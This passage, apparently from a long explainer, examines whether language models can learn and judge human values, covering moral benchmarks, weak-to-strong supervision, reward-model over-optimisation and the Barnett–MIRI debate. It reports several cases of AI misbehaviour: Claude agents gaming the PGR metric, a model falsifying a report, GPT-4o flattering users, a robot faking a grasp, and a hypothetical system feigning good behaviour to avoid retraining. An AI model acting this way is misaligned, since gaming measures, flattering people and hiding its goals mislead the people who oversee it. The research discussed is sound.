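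The savings also suggest why larger models might learn subtler concepts. A distinction that saves three bits in one sentence out of a thousand reduces a model's total penalty far more than one that saves three bits in one sentence out of ten million, so a small model tends to use its limited capacity on the more common distinction. A larger model has room for both. This explanation predicts that small models will handle common moral judgements quite well and have more trouble with unusual ones.

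Writing is a form of behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to it. Texts contain people's judgements about mistakes, but a learner has to assume these are broadly sincere. People also leave out what everyone takes for granted, and publicly praise things they ignore in private. A model that predicts writing learns what people would write about a dilemma, which is only a proxy for what they value.

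### How large does the model need to be?

Early benchmarks give a rough picture of how moral judgement improved. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, introduced ETHICS, a set of more than 130,000 examples. One part asks whether the narrator of a short story did something clearly wrong, so guessing would be right half the time. The ordinary test resembles the training examples, while the hard test uses examples chosen so that superficial clues would not reveal the answer. The benchmark gives no separate human score, but it leaves out cases on which people disagreed.

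| Model | Parameters | Ordinary test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 110 million | 86.5% | 48.7% |
| BERT-large | 340 million | 88.5% | 51.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 90.4% | 63.4% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 73.3% | 66.0% |

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is a common measure of a model's size. The first three models learned from thousands of labelled stories, while GPT-3 saw only a few examples before it answered. The smallest model did well on the ordinary test but no better than guessing on the hard one, so anyone who saw only the ordinary result would have badly overestimated what it had learned.

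BERT-large and RoBERTa-large are almost the same size, but RoBERTa-large scores 12 points higher on the hard test. Its developers trained it for longer and on about ten times as much text. Model size is therefore a poor measure of what it takes to learn moral concepts unless we also know how much text the model was trained on.

Liwei Jiang and colleagues took the supervised approach further with Delphi, described in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) and a 2025 journal article. They trained the 11-billion-parameter model on 1.7 million moral judgements. Human checkers accepted about 92% of its answers, compared with 52% of GPT-3's when GPT-3 was given no examples. Delphi could adjust its verdict to details, classing killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save your child as acceptable, and killing one to please your child as wrong. But after its public release, users found that it would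 approve of genocide if they added that this would make everyone happy. Those words were reassuring in most of the sentences it had learned from, and here they outweighed the word "genocide".

Later comparisons use general-purpose models without special moral training. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Muhammad Shahrul Zaim bin Ahmad and Kazuhiro Takemoto, 2025) tested 52 models on dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare, and compared their preferences with those of people who had answered the same kind of question. Among models that anyone can download, the larger ones were generally closer to people. Those with more than 10 billion parameters came relatively close, as did the commercial models. But newer versions of a model weren't consistently closer than older ones, and many models applied particular principles more rigidly than people do.

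A model with ten billion parameters takes up about 20 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which fits on a single graphics card. Some smaller models also do well on easier questions. For example, the 7-billion-parameter model that falsified the emergency-room wait in Reblitz-Richardson's study still recognised the honest choice as an observer. So systems far weaker than a superintelligence can broadly agree with people on familiar questions. However, they are very different from Hibbard's simple recogniser of faces and voices, because they were trained on more text than any person could read in a lifetime.

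The figure of 10 billion applies to certain models on one task, and better training data would probably lower it. Self-driving cars are also an odd test of moral understanding, because a model can match people's preference for saving more lives by counting them, without any concept of betrayal or consent.

### Does the agreement survive rewording?

Someone with a settled view about an action should give consistent answers to "Should I do it?" and "Should I refrain from doing it?" In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025) tested whether language models do this. Most of the models they studied leaned towards answering "no" however the question was worded, so a model can advise a person against doing something and also against not doing it. The models also favoured inaction more strongly than the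 people in the study did.

The models may still have had the relevant moral concepts, since the researchers traced the biases mainly to the further training that turns a language model into a chatbot. As with the tiny model that answered "yes" to everything, the information may be present even though the final answer is skewed. But anyone using such a model to judge values has to rely on its answers. If an owner can reverse the verdict by rephrasing the question, a powerful system seeking approval can do the same.

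A system that agrees with people on average can also make rare errors, and a planner that compares a huge number of options is likely to find them, as with Hibbard's second-stage agent. Testing a system on a few thousand familiar dilemmas can't rule out such errors, and the results on ETHICS suggest that errors are more common in less typical cases.

### Whose judgements?

Hibbard hoped to train machines by rewarding them for agreeing with people, so his plan depends on people agreeing with one another. People do agree on some broad principles. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse searched descriptions of 60 societies for seven kinds of cooperative behaviour, including helping relatives, returning favours and dividing resources fairly. They found 962 passages that expressed a moral view of such behaviour, and the view was favourable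 in 961. But two societies can both admire fairness and still disagree about whether a daughter should inherit as much as a son.

Disagreement becomes clearer when principles conflict. In *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), Edmond Awad and colleagues collected about 40 million decisions about self-driving cars from people in 233 countries and territories. Worldwide, people tended to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. These preferences varied in strength, and countries fell into three broad groups. In one group, which included many Asian countries, the preference for sparing the young was much weaker. The participants were volunteers who had found the experiment's website, so they probably resembled one another more than their countries' populations do.

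Awad and colleagues later studied 70,000 people in 42 countries. About 81% approved of diverting a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five, but only 51% approved of pushing a man off a footbridge to stop it. People in every country found diverting the trolley more acceptable than pushing the man, although approval levels differed considerably between countries.

These figures limit Hibbard's reward, however intelligent the machine is. If a machine must give one verdict on each case and is compared with a randomly chosen person, even a perfect learner can't score above 81% on the first dilemma or 51% on the second. Opinion on the footbridge is split almost evenly, like the tosses of Carol's nearly fair coin, so two groups of 1,000 people would often have different majorities. A capable model could instead predict how many people, and which groups, would approve, but someone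 would still have to decide what the machine should do with that prediction.

Models reproduce some people's judgements better than others'. In *Which Humans?* (2023), Mohammad Atari and colleagues compared an early ChatGPT model's answers to survey questions with those of people around the world. The more a country differed culturally from the United States, the less the model's answers resembled those of its people, with a correlation of −0.70.

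Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues (2026), in *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, describe how this can distort a text. Between June and October 2021, they asked an early version of GPT-3 to summarise laws, speeches and philosophical works from several cultures. It described an Australian firearms policy as a threat to liberty, and a humanitarian appeal by Angela Merkel as a case for controlling immigration. It turned a feminist argument by Simone de Beauvoir into dating advice that assumed men and women have fixed natures. More than 93% of GPT-3's training data was in English, much of it from the United States.

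Johnson and colleagues chose and interpreted the examples themselves, so their evidence doesn't show how often such distortions occur. The model's quality also improved noticeably between their first and second rounds of tests, and some of its errors may just have been bad summaries. That model no longer exists, and later ones have had much more training. But the mechanism they propose doesn't depend on a model being weak. Australians speak critically of "tall poppies", people who stand out too much, while Americans say that the squeaky wheel gets the grease. A model trained on far more American text will treat the second attitude as more typical, and adding more text in the same proportions won't change that.

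GPT-3 preserved the values in United Nations and UNESCO documents much better. The researchers suggest that this is because many countries negotiated these texts. Such texts might be a useful source for a machine that has to serve everyone. But negotiators often reach agreement by leaving contested questions vague, and a powerful machine would most need guidance on those questions.

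## Can a weak judge of values train a stronger system?

A weak judge can train a stronger system in two ways. It can label examples from which the stronger system learns to judge, or it can remain the judge and score whatever the stronger system produces, as in Hibbard's 2001 proposal. Researchers have tried both with language models. Strong models often learn to judge better than the weak models that labelled their examples, though least reliably when predicting people's preferences. A fixed judge works well at first but tends to fail once the stronger system searches hard enough for high scores.

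### Learning from a weaker teacher

People may one day have to supervise machines much more capable than they are. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) studied this problem by using small language models in place of the human supervisors. The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest.

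For each task, they trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then trained a large model on those labels, mistakes included. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do with a perfect teacher. They called their measure of success the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

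Suppose the weak teacher is right 60% of the time, and the large model reaches 90% when it learns from correct answers. If the large model reaches 75% when it learns from the teacher's answers, it has recovered 15 points of the 30-point gap, so the PGR is 50%. If it copied the teacher exactly, it would score 60%, and the PGR would be zero.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
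| 22 language tasks, including ethics and common sense | Above 20% even with very weak teachers, often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, sometimes above 40% when teacher and student were close in size | A chain of teachers of increasing size |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra practice at predicting the text of such conversations |

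In almost every setting the student did better than its teacher. Burns and colleagues attribute this to what the large model has already learned. It already has the concept of a sound inference, so the weak model only has to indicate that this is the concept to apply. In the same way, a short description is enough for a well-informed reader. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) supports the explanation with a theoretical argument and tests on hundreds of language model checkpoints (copies saved at different stages of training). It concludes that strong models can't improve on a weak teacher in this way without pre-training, the early stage in which a model learns from a large body of general data.

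A fairly simple machine might therefore be useful for teaching values to a stronger one, provided the stronger machine first learned a great deal about people. Hibbard's original plan did not include that first step.

The third row of the table, on reward modelling, is the most relevant to values. A reward model is a network trained to predict how people would rate an output. Developers use its predictions as the reward, in place of people's ratings, when they turn a language model into a chatbot. Burns and colleagues used the data behind ChatGPT's reward model. With the accuracies in the example above, a PGR of 10% would mean the student reached only 63% accuracy. The extra practice raised the PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. By also stopping training at the best moment, the researchers could reach 30 to 40%, but they needed the correct answers to find that moment. They did not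 determine why reward modelling went so much worse than the language tasks.

### Copying the teacher's mistakes

A student that learned its teacher's labels perfectly would also learn the teacher's errors. For reward models with a large gap between teacher and student, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell before it had seen every example once, because it had begun to learn those errors.

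The confidence method in the table is meant to prevent this by strengthening the student's own predictions even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, it raised the typical PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. But it depends on the student's confident answers being right. If the student had learned a slightly wrong idea of what people value, the method would make that error harder to correct with the labels.

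Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes, but Burns and colleagues warn that their experiment may make the problem look easier than it is. Nothing in particular would have taught their large models the quirks of small language models, whereas a future system trained on much of what people have written will be very good at predicting people's errors.

Suppose raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one in 5% of comparisons. The rule "choose the better answer" fits 95% of their labels, while "choose the answer these raters will like" fits all of them. A system that understands people well could easily learn the second rule. Burns and colleagues' large models had also probably read human-level discussions of many of the tasks during pre-training, but no such discussions would exist for abilities beyond any person's.

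### Later tests

Most early experiments tested strong models on examples like those they had trained on. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found that when the examples changed, ordinary training often made strong models perform worse than their weak teachers. They got better results by combining several weak teachers and learning which to trust.

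Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied reward models in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*. They trained each student on one collection of human preferences about helpful or harmless answers, then tested it on other collections of the same broad kind, with different prompts and raters. One student beat its teacher by 1.48 percentage points on the original collection but by only 0.52 on another. An existing method meant to produce better labels sometimes helped a great deal on new collections, but one student trained with it scored 15.67 points below its teacher on the collection it had trained on.

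Their remedy penalises the student when its internal representations drift too far from their pre-trained state. In one comparison on an unfamiliar collection, this increased the student's lead over its teacher from 0.60 points to 4.41. The method did best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons, but one student still finished 2.61 points behind its teacher on an unfamiliar collection. These results fit the idea that pre-training supplies the useful concepts and that training on narrow labels can damage them.

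Le and colleagues also report a PGR of 1,537.5%, which shows how misleading the measure can be. If a teacher scores 70.0% and the ceiling is 70.1%, a student that scores 71.5% has a PGR of 1,500%, although it beats the teacher by only 1.5 percentage points. The raw accuracies are more informative when the teacher's score is so close to the ceiling.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) analyzes the limits of the method theoretically. It concludes that the teacher has to be reasonably accurate, that its confidence has to be a good guide to how often it is right, and that the student shouldn't train on the teacher's labels for too long. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) adds that the choice of questions matters as well as the quality of the labels.

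The AI company Anthropic reported the most striking improvement in April 2026, in *Automated Alignment Researchers*. It said that two of its researchers spent seven days refining four promising methods on a pair of small models and reached a PGR of 23%. Copies of its language model Claude then worked on the problem for another five days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 97% at a cost of about $18,000.

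But PGR is a proxy, and the agents were searching for whatever raised it. In a technical account, Anthropic wrote that the agents had sometimes gamed the measure in ways its researchers had not anticipated. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the gain vanished in production. The 97% is therefore good evidence that small models hold more recoverable knowledge than people had managed to extract on this task, but much weaker evidence for a general method. Calculating PGR also required correct answers, which people wouldn't have for tasks they can't judge.

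### Searching for the highest score

Burns and colleagues measured how often a student model's judgements were right, but didn't use those judgements to train another system. A system trained to produce answers the student rates highly would tend to find the student's errors, even rare ones.

OpenAI researchers had measured this effect the year before in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Because human ratings are expensive, they replaced people with a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores, which they called "gold", as the truth. They used its preferences to train smaller judges, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised a language model against these judges while tracking the gold score.

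The simplest way to optimise is best-of-*n* sampling. A language model writes *n* answers to a question, and the judge picks the one it scores highest. Another way is reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself so that it produces answers the judge scores highly. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the small judge's score kept rising. Gao and colleagues call the decline over-optimisation.

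They measured how far optimisation had gone by the KL divergence between the optimised system and the model it started from. For each answer the optimised system gives, we take the logarithm of how many times more likely that answer has become. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms. It is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-*n* sampling, which picks the best of *n* answers, it is about log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 5.9 when *n* is 1,000.

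If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score from best-of-*n* sampling closely follows

R(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

Here α measures how quickly true quality improves at the start, and β measures how strongly the judge's flaws reduce it. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for values up to 60,000.

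With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the curve looks like this:

| Distance *d* | True gain R(*d*) | Answers the judge must choose from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 6 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 150 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 22,000 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 200 billion |
| 8 | 1.6 | about 10^28 |
| 10 | 0 | about 10^44 |

The gain peaks at 2.5 when *d* is 5 and falls to zero when *d* is 10. Beyond that, the answers are worse than with no optimisation. These coefficients are invented, and with them nobody could generate enough answers to reach the peak. With a worse judge, the gain would peak at a smaller *d*. If β were 0.25, for example, the gain would peak at only 1.0 when *d* is 2, which takes about 150 answers.

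Reinforcement learning can also move a model much further from its starting point than choosing among answers can, because each step starts from a model that earlier steps have changed. Its curve has a different shape, *d*(α − β log *d*), and the two methods can reach very different results at the same distance, so the KL divergence is a poor way to compare them.

### Why the gain disappears

Random error in the judge's scores can't explain the decline. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus independent noise, and the two vary equally. An answer that scores 4 points above average will then typically be only about 2 points better than average, because half of its apparent advantage is noise. But an answer that scores 8 points above average will still tend to be better than one that scores 4 points above.

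Gao and colleagues think the decline comes mainly from answers unlike those the judge was trained on. If longer answers were better in all its training examples, the judge may always score longer answers higher. Optimisation then keeps making answers longer after the extra length has stopped helping, which the researchers had seen in other experiments. The judge's score omits something people care about, as in the theorem about proxies that omit an attribute.

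Larger judges and more data both delayed the decline. Judges of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Gao and colleagues also optimised language models of two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. They expected the larger one to exploit the judge sooner, but true quality peaked at almost the same distance for both.

This is mildly good news for anyone hoping to control a strong system with a weak judge. But the study tested only two model sizes, and neither model could deliberately deceive the judge. Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may not hold for systems that can.

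Some newer methods train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate judge. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods over-optimise too, with a curve of the same shape as the one for reinforcement learning.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured the benefit of more data. Their gold judge had 70 billion parameters, and they trained judges of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. The highest true gain grew very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, √(log *M*). If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log *M*), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by about 40%, and doubling the gain achieved with 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons.

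For the smallest judge, a plain logarithm fitted the data almost as well, so the exact formula is uncertain. The theory behind it also assumes that knowing the quality of one answer doesn't help predict the quality of another. A judge with good concepts can learn about many answers from one comparison, so a better-informed judge might learn more from the same data. But the judges in the experiments had already learned from large amounts of text, and they still improved slowly. Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should decide how hard to optimise based on how much preference data they have.

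### A judge that liked flattery

A similar failure reached the public on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users quickly noticed that the model had become sycophantic. It praised poor ideas, and OpenAI later said that it had also fuelled people's anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

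OpenAI explained in early May that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Results from the standard tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

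The OpenAI case illustrates a problem that Gao and colleagues' experiment left out. They treated the gold judge as always right, so they measured only the gap between a learned judge and the gold judge it learned from. A thumbs-up records that someone liked an answer at the time, which is only a proxy for whether the answer was good for them, so a reward model that predicted those ratings perfectly would still have favoured some flattery. The case doesn't reproduce Gao and colleagues' curve, because OpenAI changed the rewards as well as training the model further.

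OpenAI was able to reverse the update within days because the flattery was obvious to many users and the model couldn't stop the company from replacing it. A subtler fault might have lasted much longer.

### The face a classifier likes best

Grace doubts that values are fragile, partly because of a comparison with faces. Someone who tried to define a human face by hand might well forget the nostrils, but machines that learn from photographs produce convincing faces, including the nostrils. If machines can learn something that intricate without leaving out an important part, perhaps they can learn values too.

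Soares replied that we should ask such a machine for the most face-like thing possible, and that the result wouldn't be a human face. The two arguments concern different parts of a face-making system. One well-known design has a generator, which makes pictures, and a discriminator, which is trained to distinguish them from real photographs. The generator learns to produce typical members of a category, so its most typical face is an ordinary one. The discriminator scores each picture, and nothing in its training ensures that the highest-scoring picture possible is a face. When researchers have freely adjusted pictures to raise an image classifier's score, they have often produced strange patterns that no person would mistake for the real thing.

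Grace's comparison is right about learning, since the success of face generators is good evidence that a learned concept need not lack a crucial part. The comparison also fits a system that mostly imitates, such as a language model that answers as a thoughtful person might. Soares's reply fits a system that compares a vast number of plans and carries out the one a learned judge rates highest, as Hibbard's 2001 machine would have done.

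Many real systems fall in between. Developers train a language model to imitate text and then optimise it against a judge, often with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. In an idealised version that Aouad and colleagues also tested, the probability of each answer becomes proportional to

(original probability) × e^(*b* × score)

where *b* sets the strength of the optimisation. Suppose ordinary good answers score 5, while one bizarre answer has an original probability of one in a billion but wrongly scores 20. When *b* is 1, the system gives the bizarre answer about 0.3% of the time. When *b* is 2, it gives that answer more than 9,999 times in 10,000. The judge is the same in both cases, so whether a system behaves like the face generator or like Soares's search can depend on how hard its developers push.

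A defender of Grace can reply that nobody has to push that hard, but staying close to what is typical also limits what a system can achieve. This approach works well for faces because people want typical ones. Someone who wants an exceptionally good essay, or a cure no doctor has thought of, wants something unusual and has to rely more on the judge.

People are also much better at recognising faces than at judging whether a complicated plan will turn out well. Their labels for faces are nearly always right, but a system that seeks their approval for a plan could get it by making a bad outcome look good.

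### Retraining the judge

In the face-making system, the discriminator keeps training on the generator's latest pictures as the generator improves, and learns to reject their flaws. Developers can update a reward model in the same way by collecting new human ratings of what the system now produces. A bizarre answer that the old reward model mistakenly rated highly then becomes a labelled example for training the new one.

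The invented curve from earlier shows why training new judges along the way could help so much. Optimising against one judge to *d* = 10 gains nothing. If developers stop at *d* = 5, where the gain is 2.5, and train a new judge that is as good on the new answers as the old one was at the start, the next 5 units of distance could add another 2.5. With a new judge after every unit, ten steps would add 0.9 each, for a total of 9.

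Gao and colleagues made the same kind of calculation for reinforcement learning. If developers divide a total distance *d* into *k* equal stages and retrain the judge before each, the final gold score improves by

β × *d* × log *k*

The calculation assumes that each new judge is as good as the last and that the distances add up. The researchers expected it to fail if the stages became too short, and they hadn't tested it. Retraining also doesn't reduce the part of the loss that comes from random error.

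More importantly, each new judge is only as good as the ratings it learns from. In these experiments, the gold model's scores were correct by definition, but people's ratings can be wrong. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball when it wasn't. More ratings from people watching the same view would have rewarded the trick again. Someone had to notice it and give the raters a better view.

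Retraining is therefore a good remedy for a chatbot whose developers can read its answers and withdraw a bad version. It is much less reliable for a system whose plans are too complicated for people to check, or whose first serious mistake can't be undone. None of these experiments tested a system that could foresee being retrained and behave well until the retraining ended.

Developers could try building the judge from a model as capable as the system it judges. People's ratings would then only need to point to concepts the judge had already learned, as in Burns and colleagues' experiments. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that judges with equal accuracy on ordinary comparisons also resist optimisation equally well, so a more accurate judge might be safe to optimise against for longer. Burns and colleagues left testing this to future work. They did try having each judge train a slightly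 larger one, which helped with chess puzzles but did not improve predictions of people's preferences.

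## Have language models shown that values are easier to specify than was claimed?

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, gave sensible answers to most everyday moral questions. It also usually did what its users meant, even when their instructions left things out. Later that year, the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that this should make Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) more optimistic, because it was real progress on a problem they had expected to be hard.

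### A judge that answers when asked

Barnett was writing about value specification, which means producing a function that sorts outcomes as people would. He said several times that he was not claiming anyone at MIRI had expected AI to fail to understand human values. A machine that understands values doesn't necessarily give its designers such a function, since it might lie about its judgements or say nothing. GPT-4 does answer when asked, and Barnett claimed that it could already tell good outcomes from bad ones almost as reliably as an average person, at least when they were described in writing. He expected later models that could also handle images to provide an adequate "human value function". In the kitchen robot's formula, the language model would supply U(*o*), and the designers could read the scores before the robot acted on them.

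An instruction can go wrong because it fails to capture what the person wants, or because whoever receives it doesn't want to obey. Barnett thought MIRI had expected both difficulties, and he took GPT-4 as evidence only that capturing what people want is easier than MIRI had expected. He did not claim that GPT-4 cares about the outcomes it rates highly.

Barnett also defended the average person as a fair standard. In the story of the Outcome Pump, the owner's wish leaves out the judgements the owner would make about each possible rescue, and a function that matched an ordinary person's judgements would supply them. Barnett concluded that the complexity of value is a reason for designers to have machines learn values instead of writing them out by hand, but that it is weak evidence about how hard alignment is.

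GPT-4 has less information than the function MIRI's researchers had imagined, which would take a complete physical description of the universe and return its value. GPT-4 judges a description that someone has written in words. If the planner writes it, the description may omit the mass graves in Wentworth's example, and GPT-4 will approve. A human judge who relied on the same description would make the same mistake, so this doesn't refute Barnett's comparison, but it limits how anyone could safely use GPT-4's judgments.

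### What people wrote before 2023

Barnett's argument is partly historical, so what people published before GPT-4 is better evidence than their later recollections of it. He found plenty of earlier statements that support him. In 2015 Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2016 talk, Yudkowsky used a story about programmers who give a machine the wrong utility function to explain why he expected alignment to be hard.

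In a 2017 talk, Soares used a scene from Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" and said the first difficulty was that the broom's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. He thought most of the critical work lay in designing a good way to learn values and making sure the planner used the result correctly.

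Other earlier texts support MIRI's account. Soares's 2015 paper "The Value Learning Problem" warns that a machine intelligent enough to understand its designers' intentions would not necessarily act on them. In a 2022 essay on why he expected AI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky wrote that by calling alignment difficult he meant that nobody was on course to build a very powerful system that would leave people alive, not that it was hard to get AIs to argue well about moral dilemmas. The record therefore includes both the difficulty of specifying values and the difficulty of making an AI care about them, so MIRI's later claim that the hard part was always making an AI care is accurate but incomplete.

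A commenter also argued that Yudkowsky had clearly expected AI to grasp human concepts only after it became superintelligent, or very slightly before. Bensinger answered that a wrong forecast about language doesn't show that Yudkowsky thought language was a major part of the problem. He doubted that Yudkowsky would have considered much of the problem solved if someone had told him in 2008 that machines would understand English years before they became dangerous. Yudkowsky acknowledged that he hadn't expected GPT-4.

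Bensinger is probably right about what Yudkowsky would have said, but the forecast still mattered. Bensinger's 2013 argument is weaker now that designers can consult a system that understands people fairly well before they write a superintelligence's goal. Soares similarly agreed that one possible reason to expect an indifferent AI doesn't apply to language models. The reason was that humanity would be completely foreign to a simple machine that had developed with little exposure to people.

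### Predicting values and having them

Yudkowsky replied to Barnett that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He distinguished getting something into an AI's predictions from getting it into its preferences, and said MIRI had always been talking about preferences. In his account, complexity matters because nobody has a reliable way to instil a goal, and an unreliable method that might get a single yes-or-no choice right is much less likely to get every detail of a complicated goal right. He thought GPT-4's predictions did not bring anyone closer to a reliable method.

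Barnett felt that Yudkowsky was responding to an argument Barnett hadn't made, since Barnett had accepted the difference between predicting and preferring from the start. Another participant tried to summarize their remaining disagreement, and Barnett called the summary reasonably accurate. Because values are complex, designers can't expect to arrive at them by chance. But designers can now refer to them very briefly by telling the machine to ask GPT what is good. In the earlier notation, K(V | W) is small when W is a model that answers questions.

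A critic replied that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is also a short instruction, and nobody thinks it solves part of the alignment problem. Phoning a moral philosopher wouldn't solve it either. Others called this a bad analogy because a person on the phone thinks more slowly than the machine, doesn't know the background to its decision and couldn't absorb all of it. They said a language model built into the machine could share the machine's world model and follow its reasoning at every step.

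This deals with the practical problems of a phone call, but it doesn't explain why the machine would act on the advice, however quickly it arrives. Designers could try to make the model's verdicts the machine's goal. But GPT-4's verdicts are answers that people tend to approve of, so they are still a proxy for human values. One commenter considered this the strongest objection to Barnett. A system that searched hard for high ratings might exploit the proxy's errors, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

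### Is an average person's judgement good enough?

Soares made a related objection. He said the hard part of value specification was always singling out concepts that are "robustly worth optimizing for", meaning that the result would still be good however hard a superintelligence pursued them, and never answering questions about what to do in a particular situation. GPT-4 can answer such questions. If Alice is in labour and your car has a flat tyre, for example, it says to call an ambulance, as a sensible person would. But someone can answer every ethical dilemma well and still be unable to single out concepts that are robustly worth optimizing for.

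Barnett thought this understated GPT-4's abilities, since it grasps much subtler points than whether to call an ambulance. He argued that if ordinary people can identify what is worth optimising for, GPT-4 nearly can too, and if they can't, it is unclear who could. Soares answered that people can't identify this directly, but thought careful people might do so indirectly, by setting up a process in which they deliberate for a long time and a machine acts on their conclusions. He didn't think a language model's simulation of people could replace them, because small errors in how it models human reflection might compound and lead to very different conclusions.

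Barnett asked for a prediction that could show which of them was right. Soares offered one but warned that it tested the relevant ability only tangentially. He did not expect the next generation of models, if trained only on text from before 1990, to invent something like Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition when asked what superintelligent machines should do. This would be a good test of whether models can do original philosophy, but most people would fail it too, so it can't settle whether models judge outcomes as well as an average person.

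One commenter thought the two sides meant different things by "human values". Barnett and most other commenters meant people's present judgements, which GPT-4 can report. MIRI meant something closer to the judgements people would endorse after long reflection. The commenter thought working out the latter might be as hard as original scientific research, and well beyond GPT-4.

Barnett agreed that a machine meant to run the future by itself would need the more demanding kind of values. But Yudkowsky had recommended building machines for limited tasks first, and had written that describing how to do one task safely might be simpler than describing everything people value. The specification for a machine that cures a disease has to rule out killing the patients, but it doesn't need to include a theory of the good life. For machines of this kind, GPT-4's ability to interpret ordinary intentions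 is clear progress on specification, and Barnett has the stronger argument on this point.

Yudkowsky had another reason for not wanting to put a language model's moral opinions in charge. He preferred to instil concepts such as corrigibility, low impact and mild optimisation, which he thought were missing from the training data because people don't have such values in everyday life. A commenter replied that people do write about them. "Keep doing what these people say" is a fair start on corrigibility, and a model trained on text about an idea can represent it even if few people live by it.

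### When every goal is easier to describe

The short description that Barnett's side relied on may help less than it appears to. Another commenter pointed out that as a model's understanding of the world improves, every goal becomes easier to describe in the model's terms, including goals nobody wants it to have. The length of the intended goal's description therefore matters only in comparison with the descriptions of competing goals.

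Suppose the probability that training produces a goal G is proportional to 2^(−K(G | W)), so each extra bit of description halves the probability. The description lengths in this table are invented.

| Goal | Bits needed in a small model | Bits needed in a better model |
|---|---|---|
| What these people value | 1,000 | 60 |
| What these people will approve of | 980 | 40 |

The intended goal has become much easier to describe, but it still takes 20 more bits to describe than seeking approval does. In either model, training is 2^20, or about a million, times more likely to produce a system that seeks approval than one that pursues the intended goal.

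The calculation assumes that both goals fit the training data equally well. Trainers can change this by including things that people approve of at first and later regret, if they can recognise them. This doesn't work for a system that has some other long-term goal and behaves well only to avoid retraining, because that goal fits everything the trainers see. The commenter saw one hopeful sign in the success of language models, which is that predicting text may be a fairly easy goal to instil, possibly even easier than a deceptive one, but thought this could go either way.

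All of this assumes that GPT-4 predicts human preferences without having any. Another participant asked Yudkowsky how he could know that, since nobody had looked inside the model and found its motives. Vojta Kovarik, who otherwise shared MIRI's view, accepted that current models do care about people's preferences. He thought the problem had always been to make powerful AIs care robustly, meaning that they care about nothing else, apply their concern correctly in new situations, and keep doing so under much stronger optimisation. Experiments can test parts of this robustness, but it is hard to see what would settle whether GPT-4 "really" cares.

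### The 2025 book and its critics

Yudkowsky and Soares give their more recent position in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). *IABIED Book Review* summarises their argument as being that building superintelligent AI in the near future would almost certainly cause human extinction. Soares explained on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if the machines don't care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die as a side effect, even if the machines don't hate anyone.

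The book's online supplement discusses friendly chatbots at length. *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?* compares a language model to an actress who learns to predict each of the drunks in a bar. She can imitate any of them without getting drunk, and being drunk would make her predictions worse. It argues that even if a company trained a model only on the kindest things people have ever written, the model's kindness would be a performance.

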